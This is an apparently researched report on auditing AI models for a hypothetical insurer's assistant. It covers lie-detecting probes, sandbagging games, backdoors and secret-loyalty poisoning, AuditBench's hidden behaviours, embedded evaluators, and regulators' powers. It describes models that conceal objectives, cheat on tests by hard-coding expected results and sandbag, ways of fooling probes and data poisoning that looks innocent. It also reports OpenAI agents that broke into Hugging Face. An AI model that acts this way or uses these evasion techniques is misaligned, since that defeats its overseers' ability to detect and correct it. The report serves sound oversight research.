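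The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. The 1,650 small classifiers trained for this task had different gaps. Full access to the hidden layers reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03 compared with predictions alone. Increasing the sample from four queries to 100 reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large. This makes sense because the gap is defined by the model's outputs, which a black-box auditor already has. If the insurer's assistant recommended whether to pay claims, a regulator could test it for bias without seeing inside the model.

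Access mattered far more for spotting falsified answers. In this task, a dishonest developer received a query and returned the model's response to a different but similar input, chosen to look plausible. Goyal and colleagues measured success by AUROC, the area under the curve also used for the sepsis models. Here it is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen falsified answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one.

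When the auditor saw only yes-or-no predictions, AUROC stayed at about 0.5, which is chance, no matter how many queries it made. The model's raw score added 0.08 on average, the hidden layer closest to the output added 0.06, and the layer closest to the input added another 0.05. This layer probably helps because it retains details of the input, so the auditor can notice that the activations belong to a different question. The developer in this experiment returned real activations from the wrong input. A developer that invented activations might be harder to catch, although Goyal and colleagues expect many layers to be harder to fake than a single prediction.

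The third task used four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Each had answered true-or-false questions, sometimes under an instruction to deceive, and the probe had to decide whether a reply was a lie. Goyal and colleagues report these average AUROCs across the language models:

| Transcripts for training the probe | No hidden layers | One hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | not stated | 0.92 |
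| 3,000 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

Access to one layer of activations raised AUROC slightly more than a 30-fold increase in transcripts did. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. An auditor who cannot get full access could therefore ask for one layer and lose very little. The benefit varied between models. With only the text of the reply, AUROC ranged from 0.78 for Mistral's model to 0.91 for Google's Gemma, and for Mistral's model more transcripts could make up for the missing layers.

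Even with an AUROC of 0.98, most of a probe's flags can be false when lies are rare. Suppose 20 of the insurer's 200,000 monthly conversations contain a lie, and the insurer sets the probe to flag 1 per cent of honest replies. If the scores for lies and honest replies follow normal distributions with equal spread, the probe would catch about 14 of the 20 lies and wrongly flag about 2,000 conversations. Staff could review that many, but they could not treat a flag as proof of lying.

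### Probes on unfamiliar lies

A lie detector is useful for finding hidden objectives only if it works on lies that its makers did not anticipate. Goyal and colleagues tested their probes on three other kinds of lie: denying knowledge to a user with harmful intentions, choosing a false answer in a similar situation, and making a false claim about the model itself. With full access and as many transcripts as possible, average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the familiar kind of lie to 0.67 on the new ones. Under the same assumptions, a probe with an AUROC of 0.67 would catch about one of the insurer's 20 lies while raising the same 2,000 false alarms.

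On one of the new kinds of lie, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance. More training data usually made performance on new kinds slightly worse, and access to more layers did the same for some kinds. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes may have partly learned to recognise the instruction to deceive, but a model pursuing a hidden objective would not have received that instruction.

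A model's harmless habits can also distort a probe's results. In the sandbagging game, the red team noticed that lie detectors sometimes reacted to double negatives, so it trained Baobab to overuse double negatives, which caused false alarms. The probes correctly indicated deception in one of the sandbagging models, and the blue team would have done somewhat better by relying on them more. But the team did not trust the probes because it had no good way to calibrate their scores or check what they measured.

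The game's rules also prevented the red team from training its models to defeat such probes, which earlier research had shown to be possible. A probe is therefore most credible if the developer did not use it, or anything close to it, during training, and an auditor who relies on one should ask whether the developer did.

### Training data

A tester with access to the training data can also look for a planted behaviour by searching for the examples that taught it. The data contains those examples even if tests of the model never include the trigger.

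Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained versions of the open-weight model Qwen 2.5 to secretly favour one politician. If a user expressed extreme views that would benefit the politician, the model encouraged the user to act on them, including through violence. It refused when the views would benefit someone else. In new conversations that met the right conditions, the main models encouraged the user to act about 70 per cent of the time.

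The researchers then audited the models through prompts, giving the auditor progressively more information. An auditor who knew only that models can have secret loyalties found nothing with any of five techniques. Knowing what kind of user triggered the behaviour did not help either. When the auditor knew which politician the model favoured, the most successful technique exposed the loyalty in 17 per cent of 30 attempts on one model and less often on the others.

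Screening the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger took random samples of 100 training conversations from mixtures in which 3 to 12.5 per cent of the examples were poisoned, and had another language model rate how concerning each conversation was from one to five. At the highest level of poisoning, five of the seven conversations with the top rating were poisoned. At the lowest, one of three was, and one poisoned example would be enough to start an investigation.

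These were very high levels of poisoning. If an attacker hid 250 malicious documents among ten million, a random sample of 100 would have only about a 0.25 per cent chance of including one, so the tester would have to screen every document. The rating model gave its top score to about 2 per cent of the harmless conversations, and at that rate it would flag about 200,000 harmless documents. Lamerton and Roger also warn that an attacker can design data that looks innocent but still teaches the behaviour.

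Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping auditable records of what data a developer used and where it came from. An auditor could then start with material from unreliable sources, such as public code repositories that anyone can edit. The EU Code of Practice reserves for authorities the details of how the developer obtained and selected its data, so a regulator could begin this work but the insurer could not.

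### Looking for a hidden objective

In a 2025 auditing game by Marks and colleagues, researchers trained a model to pursue and conceal an objective, and four teams tried to find out what it was. The objective was a form of reward hacking, in which a model seeks high scores in training without doing what its developer wanted. Three teams succeeded. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with the weights and training data found the objective, while the team limited to API access did not.

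The game, often cited in favour of white-box access, had only one team without that access, and that team's failure could reflect the team itself as much as its lack of access. The successful teams had both the model's weights and its training data, so the result does not show which made the difference.

A much larger comparison is less favourable to tools that examine a model's internals. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught some models the behaviour with example conversations and others with documents describing it, then trained all of them not to confess.

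The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them described the real behaviour. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of audits. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent without using the model's internals. In this tool, a second AI model wrote many varied openings, and the audited model continued them as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Tools based on activations raised the average from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on some of the easier models, but made the agent slightly worse on models with more thorough training against confession. For the hardest group, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

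The internal tools often found relevant evidence that the agent failed to use. One of them, a sparse autoencoder, breaks activations down into features that people can interpret. It was used on a model that secretly cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing the expected test results into its code. The tool identified features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for the cheating. When the hidden behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation, the same tool increased the agent's success from one audit in 16 to eight, because the features gave the agent a specific topic to ask about. With each of two black-box tools, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 audits.

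Despite these results, the insurer may still need more access than it has. The best black-box tools let the agent control the raw text that goes into the model, for example by writing the beginning of the model's reply or by making it write the user's next message. A host that accepts only ordinary chat messages would not allow this. Sheshadri and colleagues also note that they planted the behaviours through narrow fine-tuning, which may leave clearer traces than an objective that develops gradually during training. A more capable auditing agent might make better use of the internal tools.

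### Triggers that no search will find

A planted backdoor is hard to find from outside because the attacker can choose any trigger. As Che and colleagues note, there are vastly more possible strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe. If a model has 100,000 tokens to choose from, the number of 20-token strings is:

100,000²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰

A tester who tried a billion strings a second for a century would cover about 3 × 10¹⁸ strings and have about a 3 in 10⁸² chance of finding a single random trigger.

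This argument assumes that the attacker picked the trigger at random, that only the complete trigger has any effect, and that the tester can only send prompts. Real triggers may be easier to find. An attacker who wants the backdoor to activate in ordinary use has to choose a trigger that occurs in ordinary use, such as a company's name, and careless training can make a backdoor activate on inputs similar to its trigger. For comparison, Lamerton and Roger planted a simple backdoor triggered by a fixed phrase. Early in training, it activated on as many as 21 per cent of the inputs that should not have triggered it, but this fell to 1 per cent after more training.

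A tester with white-box access doesn't have to assume that the test prompts will set off a backdoor, because the weights must contain something that responds to its trigger. Lamerton and Roger cite research in which simple probes detected one known type of backdoored model, but say it is unclear whether the result extends to models trained specifically to deceive. Nobody has shown that a tester with the weights can find every backdoor. If a white-box inspection finds none, a backdoor is less likely, but how much less likely depends on how well the same methods find planted ones. AuditBench suggests that they miss many.

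### Skill, time and computing power

Probes take almost no computing to train. Those that Goyal and colleagues used for language models had about 1,200 to 30,000 parameters, and making them 25 times larger added at most 0.035 to AUROC. Most of the computing goes into running the audited model to record its activations. A model with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 gigabytes of memory at 16-bit precision, plus more for the data it is processing.

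Fine-tuning a model used to require much greater computing resources than running it, but a technique called LoRA has reduced the difference. It leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additions to them. For a table of weights with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, a typical LoRA addition has about 260,000 numbers to adjust, compared with 67 million in the table.

Skilled people are probably harder to get than hardware. The blue team in the sandbagging game had three or four specialists and up to 240 person-hours for five models, or 48 per model, and still misjudged most of the models. Sheshadri and colleagues had to filter the output of their internal tools in several stages before the auditing agent could use it. An insurer that got activations from its host would probably learn little from them without outside help.

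### Which claims partial access could settle

A developer can give partial access to a model's internals through a controlled interface, without handing over the weights. The table shows how much this access could help verify each type of claim.

| Claim | Would partial access be enough? | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant quotes the correct clause 95 per cent of the time | Black-box access is already enough; output probabilities can reduce the number of answers needed | Whether the test questions resemble real ones |
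| The assistant hardly ever leaks a file | Partly; output probabilities can measure the chance of a specific leak | Leaks in other words, and faults in the database |
| The answers come from the model that the developer tested | Partly; output probabilities can reveal changes, and activations can expose some falsified answers | Which weights are running, unless the host also provides attestation or a proof |
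| The safeguards withstand prompts that nobody has tried yet | Yes, for a cautious estimate; fine-tuning through a controlled interface can provide it | How much the estimate exaggerates the risk from prompts alone |
| The model lacks a dangerous capability | Often, if the tester can fine-tune on the right task and has a correct demonstration | Abilities that the chosen training does not bring out |
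| The model has no hidden objective or backdoor | No | Even full access with training data can only make one less likely |

Output probabilities are probably the most useful addition for the insurer. They help with claims it has to check anyway, and its staff can interpret them with ordinary statistics. The fine-tuning tests concern capabilities such as designing pathogens, which an insurer itself has no reason to test.

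### What a deployer of open weights can do

An insurer that ran an open-weight model on its own servers could do most of this without asking anyone. It could compute the exact probability of any answer and use gradients to search for wording that would make an invoice work as an attack on the model. It could also record the activations from every conversation and train a probe on replies that its staff had marked as false. The probe would then learn from the assistant's real mistakes, which would reduce the problem of unfamiliar lies. However, a false reply in an insurance chat is more often an error than a lie.

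The insurer could also test how easily the model's safeguards can be removed. *TamperBench* (2026) is a toolkit that combines attacks, defences and standard measures of a model's refusals and general ability. It covers harmless fine-tuning as well as deliberate attacks, so the insurer could use it before and after training the model on claims letters. If refusals weakened while performance on claims stayed the same, the insurer would know that its own training had weakened them.

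The insurer could keep the same file of weights indefinitely, and nobody could change it remotely. A test result from January would still describe the model in June if the insurer had not changed the software around it. With a hosted model, the insurer has to rely on version pinning, monitoring and the host's assurances.

With the weights alone, the insurer still would not have the training data, so it could not look for poisoned examples unless the developer had published the data. It would also have no host to screen traffic or answer questions, and would have to build its own filters. It could not apply what it learned to a closed model either. Goyal and colleagues found such large differences between four language models that they warn against basing one model's access requirements on another.

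Open weights also give attackers a copy to practise on. A dishonest policyholder could download the model used by the insurer's assistant, use its gradients to develop an attack, and then try the attack on the assistant. The insurer would therefore have to assume that attackers know the model as well as it does. The policyholder could also strip the safeguards from his own copy, but that would not change the insurer's.

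## What outside evaluators see, and how much of it reaches deployers

The insurer cannot look inside its model, but it can use the findings of outside evaluators who have looked. It can rely more on their report if they had enough access to support their conclusions and the developer let them publish what they found. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that developers usually set the terms of access and publication in individual contracts that the public rarely sees. Readers therefore often have to work out the conditions of an evaluation before judging its result.

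### Scales for access and assurance

Charnock and colleagues propose a common vocabulary for these conditions. The EU Code of Practice expects developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't explain what that means in practice. The researchers separate access to the model from information about it, such as its training data, safeguards and internal test results. They treat time as a third element, ranging from no access before release to more than 20 business days. An evaluator who gets a model's weights for two days may learn less than one who spends a month with an ordinary API and the developer's full test records.

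The researchers then define three access levels, which they believe correspond to three phrases in the Code.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Phrase in the Code | Where it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | "best practice" | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | "the state of the art" | A release with a significant jump in capability |
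| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | "more innovative" processes | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the evaluators' results |

"Best practice" is the lowest level here, so the phrase alone is no reason for a deployer to be impressed. The mapping is only the researchers' interpretation of the Code, and they expect the standards may change.

Even AL1 can give evaluators more access than the insurer has. With black-box access before release, they may be able to read the model's written reasoning, switch off the filters or query a version that doesn't refuse. The insurer can test only the commercial service, where filters may hide what the model can do and limits on the number of requests may keep the sample small.

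Brundage and colleagues rate an audit's conclusions rather than the auditor's access. Their four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, indicate how much the auditor had to take on trust. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mainly cover one system. At the higher levels, they verify more themselves and examine the whole company, including its security, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions. Only at AAL-4 could an auditor rule out significant deception by the company.

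The paper describes AAL-1 as the highest level that current audits reach and recommends AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. According to the paper, AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. If this is right, every outside report the insurer can read today depends to some extent on the developer's honesty. Some contributors to the paper work for evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would get more work if developers followed its advice. But these contributors have no obvious reason to understate the quality of current audits.

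AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. Charnock and colleagues quote its requirement for "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". The access needed therefore depends on the claim being tested. An API may be enough to measure how often a model refuses harmful requests, but it is not enough to rule out a hidden objective. The researchers note that AEF-1 does not specify which access method each case requires, so two evaluations could both follow it with very different access.

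Outside evaluators have often had little time. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra in 2026. Rushed evaluators may miss a dangerous ability, or may have no time to rerun a faulty test that made the model look more dangerous than it is.

An evaluation can also combine elements of different access levels. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol through an API. OpenAI gave METR access to the final version of the model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning, along with updated answers to a questionnaire about key safety claims. By Charnock and colleagues' definitions, this is still black-box access to the model, but with more than minimal information. A report that listed only the access level would leave out the questionnaire,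 and readers would not know which statements came from OpenAI and which from METR's own tests.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In August 2026, outside researchers published an investigation of how OpenAI's agents had behaved when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Goyal and colleagues describe it as the only external investigation of the incident and summarise the terms:

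- Three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days.
- They could address only seven questions agreed in advance.
- They could not query the main model involved.
- OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

Two of the three researchers worked for METR and the third for another non-profit, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). OpenAI gave them two days on site and later invited them back twice.

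Six days for three people is at most 18 person-days. The team in the sandbagging game had up to 30 person-days and still misjudged most of its models. The tasks were different, but the comparison gives some idea of how little evaluators can do in 18 person-days.

Because there was so much material, the researchers gave much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged in their report that these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote afterwards that the agents' outputs were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. A conclusion that a person checked against the original records is therefore stronger than one that depends on an agent's summary, and readers need to know which conclusions a person checked.

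The ban on querying the model limited what the researchers could learn about why the model acted as it did. Suppose an agent's log shows that it read an instruction and then attacked a server. An investigator who could query the model would rerun the situation without the instruction to see whether the model still attacked. With only the logs, the investigator has to infer the cause from what the agent wrote at the time, which may be incomplete or misleading.

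If the report does not mention a problem outside the seven agreed questions, that is no evidence that the problem did not exist. Its positive findings are stronger evidence, because the researchers worked inside OpenAI's offices with material that outsiders do not normally see.

### Evaluators inside the developer

An embedded evaluator works inside the developer for weeks or months instead of testing a nearly finished model from outside. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons for embedding evaluators. Some of the worst risks may arise while the developer is using a model internally, long before release. Many risks depend as much on the company's procedures and monitoring as on the model. A model that recognises a test may also behave differently during it. Apollo argues that tests of the final version could not have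 caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

OpenAI had already tried a small version of this arrangement. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and the devices they used never left the building.

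In September, Anthropic pledged to give independent embedded evaluators employee-level access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same on 12 September, according to the newsletter thezvi. Apollo Research, which hoped to do such work, warned later that month in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that the arrangements might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on the company's decisions.

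OpenAI announced its agreements with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked them to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. The four assessors have different tasks and terms.

| Assessor | Task | Access | Main limits |
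|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models try to undermine their developer's controls, and whether their reasoning would reveal it | Relevant code and data; training records with the model's reasoning and rewards; queries to intermediate versions | Only agreed claims, models and periods |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model from that run; transcripts from training and tests; monitoring records | One training run; a second assessment, of monitoring, still needs an agreement on scope |
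| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models with their raw reasoning; selected tests; transcripts; documents setting out the safety case | No publication of results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Analyse models' internals during training to find faults and improve alignment | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

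In reinforcement learning, a model tries things and receives rewards for good results. This is one of the training stages at which a model might learn to deceive its overseers if deception earned a reward.

In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo says it is sending six people for four months. If they work full time, that is about 520 person-days, nearly 30 times the effort of the Hugging Face investigation. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week engagement starting in early December. Transluce and OpenAI also plan a more complete assessment in early 2027, which would include information on how test results influence model release decisions.

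Apollo may speak only to employees whom OpenAI has authorised, though UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that it can suggest candidates. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if other employees approach Apollo's team, Apollo must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. It also quotes Sydney Von Arx, an AI safety researcher, as saying that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

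### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Critics argue that these terms are far from what Altman promised. Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, says the assessors have very narrow scopes and only two of the four seem able to talk to employees at all. She thinks employees are important because they can tell an evaluator what it is missing. It would be odd for an employee to have no Slack and be able to discuss company information only with approved colleagues.

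The assessors' own statements support much of this criticism. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. METR had said in October that independent experimenters should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that its agreement with METR was narrower than METR's proposal. Mother Jones is not a neutral observer, because its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but it is citing OpenAI's own footnote.

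The newsletter thezvi points out that none of the assessments is designed to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This gap matters more to a regulator than the missing Slack account itself. An assessor could find that a test was well designed without learning whether managers ignored its result. Internal messages and unrestricted conversations with staff would be among the best evidence on that question.

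Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also see the terms as a retreat. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in his last week he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public promise, and nobody had a good answer. The dismissals were reportedly over information shared during an outside safety collaboration. They give the three a grievance against OpenAI, but could also make other employees more cautious about talking to an assessor.

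In a statement to NPR, OpenAI spokesperson Gaby Raila replied that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time. The company also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and that they have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, described the access as deep and said it covers the tools and models that matter most for checking key safety claims.

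The reply explains why a company might start with a pilot, but it doesn't show that the pilot provides employee-like access. Based on the published terms, the critics are right about the promise. The AEF-1 test is more useful for the separate question of whether the access is sufficient for a particular finding. METR's access to versions, transcripts and monitoring records may well be enough for conclusions about one training run, but it would not support a conclusion about how OpenAI manages safety in general.

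### Payment and other business

An evaluator may depend on the developer for money, future access or both. Transluce is not accepting payment for its pilot, though OpenAI will cover the computing costs and provide devices and a workspace. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Refusing payment removes one source of pressure, but Transluce still needs OpenAI's agreement for the larger assessment planned for 2027.

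An evaluator's other dealings with a developer can affect its independence as much as a fee. Apollo Research has worked with OpenAI on ways to prevent models from scheming against their developers. That work gives Apollo useful experience, but it may also have to assess methods it helped to test. Goodfire will use its platform to help OpenAI debug its models, which the newsletter thezvi compares to contract work. The newsletter also cites a report by *The Information* that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. None of this proves that a finding is biased, but readers should know about it before treating Goodfire's conclusions as independent.

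Brundage and colleagues propose requiring auditors to disclose their financial relationships with developers and observe a cooling-off period when moving between auditing and industry. Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for a developer to shop for a favourable auditor, and an "auditor of auditors" could withdraw accreditation from those who did poor work. The researchers also call for payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessments also cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, but each of the four assessors has its own terms rather than a standard contract.

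Embedding can make evaluators dependent on the developer. Goyal and colleagues contrast a small group of embedded evaluators, who have significant access, with a larger body of outside auditors, who are more independent but see less. A deployer can use both, for example by giving more weight to an embedded evaluator's finding if outside auditors who needed nobody's permission saw similar behaviour in the released model.

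### What evaluators may publish

Developers' control over what evaluators publish has varied considerably, even within one company. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the whole post because METR had received sensitive information. METR disclosed this at the top of the post.

For the review of the monitoring system, METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what had been redacted. According to CNA, some earlier evaluations had allowed such disclosure, and the two organisations expected more transparency in future. The summary still reported that they had found several vulnerabilities, but a deployer who reads it can't tell how much is missing.

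The November agreements are better in this respect. Transluce has editorial control over its report. OpenAI may ask it to redact intellectual property and other non-public information, but Transluce may tell readers if the redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It will also list the access it requested and which requests OpenAI declined, and it will use AEF-1 to document its working conditions.

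Apollo has similar rights. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because the conclusion is unfavourable. Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

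These rights make redactions easier to interpret. Suppose Apollo writes that it found no attempts by models to evade monitoring, and adds that OpenAI removed the number of agents Apollo examined. The insurer can then treat the conclusion as weak evidence, since Apollo might have examined ten agents or ten million. Without the note, the insurer might mistake the same conclusion for strong evidence.

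Transluce will give its unredacted report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can also take disputes about access or redactions to that committee. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement, in which boards, executives and sometimes regulators receive the full report and everyone else gets a summary or a redacted version. Under either arrangement, deployers get only the public version, even if they are responsible for a system that depends on the model.

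### Why developers limit access

Developers have reasons to be careful about giving outside evaluators access. Charnock and colleagues explain that an evaluator who can fine-tune a model and study its filters will learn how to get around them, and a leak of that knowledge would help attackers. A malicious evaluator could use a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests to plan a cyberattack. Evaluators who work for several companies might unintentionally carry technical knowledge from one to another. According to CNA, AI companies worry that embedded staff could take proprietary information to rivals.

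Outside evaluations also take up employees' time and can delay a release. Someone has to set up access, answer questions and supervise the evaluators, and the people who understand the model best are probably busy working on the next one.

Charnock and colleagues believe that methods from other industries can reduce most of these problems:

- Controlled interfaces can allow selected white-box tests.
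- Temporary accounts can expire automatically and give each person only the information needed for the task.
- Logs can record which files somebody opened and what they did with them.
- Particularly sensitive documents can stay in a reading room on the developer's premises.
- A liaison officer and a standard protocol can reduce the time spent on negotiations.

Some newer methods still need work. Secure enclaves can let an evaluator analyse protected data without copying it, but they require all parties to be online at the same time. Brundage and colleagues suggest using AI to summarise material too sensitive to share directly. The experience of the Hugging Face investigators is a reason for caution, because evaluators would depend on summaries they could not check against the original.

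A developer can protect its secrets and still leave evaluators free to decide what to look at, for example by having them use company devices on company premises. Letting evaluators deal only with approved employees also protects secrets and saves staff time, but it lets the developer influence what they find out. Charnock and colleagues list reputational damage from the discovery of worrying behaviour among developers' concerns. For a deployer, that is a poor reason to withhold access, because such behaviour is what the deployer most needs to learn about from the report.

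### Questions for an outside report

The questions about versions, safeguards, effort and graders that apply to a system card apply to outside reports too. A deployer should also ask:

1. Which claim did the evaluators examine, and who chose it?
2. Did they check the developer's tests or run their own?
3. What access did they request, and what did the developer refuse?
4. Which statements depend on the developer's word or on an AI agent's analysis?
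5. How many people worked on the evaluation, and for how long?
6. Who paid, and what other business do the evaluator and the developer have with each other?
7. Who could change or block the report, and does it disclose any redactions?
8. What date do the findings describe, and what would make them out of date?

The second question matters because the word "assessment" covers very different kinds of work. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes confirmatory assessments, which examine whether the developer carried out its tests properly and drew justified conclusions, from robustness assessments, which use independent methods. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI similarly says that outside assessments either confirm safety claims or provide additional evidence for them. Transluce will mainly do confirmatory work, judging the quality and coverage of OpenAI's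 tests. METR can choose its own priorities and experiments within the training run it examines. If Transluce found the tests sound, OpenAI's reported results would be more credible, but that finding might provide little evidence about a problem that none of the tests was designed to find.

The review of the monitoring system illustrates the last question. METR and Redwood assessed the system as it existed on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it while they worked. When they announced their findings on 22 October, the description was three months old. OpenAI said it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. A deployer should therefore record the vulnerabilities as an independent finding and the fixes as a claim by OpenAI. Brundage and colleagues recommend that every audit finding list the conditions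 under which it remains valid and expire automatically when those conditions no longer hold.

### What the insurer can learn

Outside reports of this kind will do little to show that the assistant quotes the right policy clause or that it never shows one customer another's file, because none of OpenAI's four assessors is examining insurance policies or the insurer's database. If the reports named the exact snapshot tested, they could help the insurer check whether it is using the same model. But many of the planned assessments cover intermediate versions and internal models that the insurer will never use, and the insurer would still need evidence connecting those versions to the one its host serves.

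The reports are most relevant to the claim that the model has no hidden objective. Apollo's work addresses it fairly directly, because a model that secretly undermined its developer's controls would be pursuing an objective of its own. Suppose that such a model exists and the assessors publish a report that finds nothing wrong. This could happen because the agreed scope left out the relevant evidence, because the assessors missed it, or because the finding did not reach the public version. If s, d and r are the chances of getting past each of these obstacles, then:

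P(clean report | hidden objective) = 1 − s × d × r

If a model without a hidden objective always gets a clean report, the insurer can multiply its old odds by this number. Suppose it starts with a 2 per cent probability of a hidden objective, and s, d and r are all 0.8. The formula gives 0.49, so a clean report lowers the probability to about 1 per cent. If the scope is narrow and s is 0.3, the probability falls only to about 1.6 per cent. Even perfect assessors with full freedom to publish could then lower it only to 1.4 per cent.

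The numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but the calculation shows why the insurer should look at the scope before the assessors' reputation. If the developer can remove any unfavourable finding without leaving a trace, r could be close to zero, and a clean report would barely change the insurer's estimate.

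## What regulators can demand and inspect

Outside evaluators see what a developer agrees to show them, but some public authorities have a legal right to see more. The European Commission has the strongest powers, which extend to the model itself. By early December 2026, it appeared to have used only the mildest, the power to ask questions. Government testing institutes in Britain and the United States have much more practice testing models, but they need the developer's consent to test one before release or without its safeguards.

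### The file for the AI Office

Annex XI of the AI Act sets out what the documentation that Article 53 reserves for authorities must contain. For every general-purpose model, it must cover design, training, data, computation and energy use. For a model with systemic risk, the developer must also describe its evaluations in detail, including the results, criteria and metrics. It must also describe any adversarial testing by its own staff or outsiders.

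Developers that have signed the Safety and Security chapter of the EU Code of Practice also write a Model Report for each model with systemic risk. They normally have to give it to the AI Office by the time they release the model, and the public gets at most a summary. The report sets out the risks the developer considered, how it tested for them and why it finds the remaining risk acceptable. It includes random samples of inputs and outputs from the tests, so an official can check whether the grader marked the answers sensibly.

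The file may also contain an independent assessment. Signatories must have outside evaluators assess such a model unless it has already been shown to be comparably safe or the developer could not find evaluators after a reasonable effort, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety. The access signatories give evaluators can include activations, gradients and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not store or analyse the evaluators' test inputs or the model's replies without permission.

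Most of the file is still the developer's own account. An official who reads it gets plenty of information about how the model was developed and tested, but has no independent way to check it.

### Requests for information

Under *Article 91* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can request this documentation and anything else it needs to assess whether a developer complies. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue", an informal discussion with the developer. A formal request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The scientific panel, a group of independent experts that supports the AI Office, can ask the Commission to send a request.

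The AI Office can settle some questions by requesting information that a deployer cannot get. It could ask which model snapshot produced each figure in a system card, which only one of the nine developers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample discloses. It could also ask how many times the developer ran a test and what the other scores were, which would expose selective reporting. The threat of a fine discourages false answers, but a developer can report only what it knows. If it never tested whether its model mixes up two people's documents, the AI Office would learn from an honest answer only that the test was not done.

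The Commission has been able to enforce these requests since 2 August 2026, and it sent the first ones later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. In one, the Commission asked about security, independent evaluation and monitoring after release. It did not name the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office.

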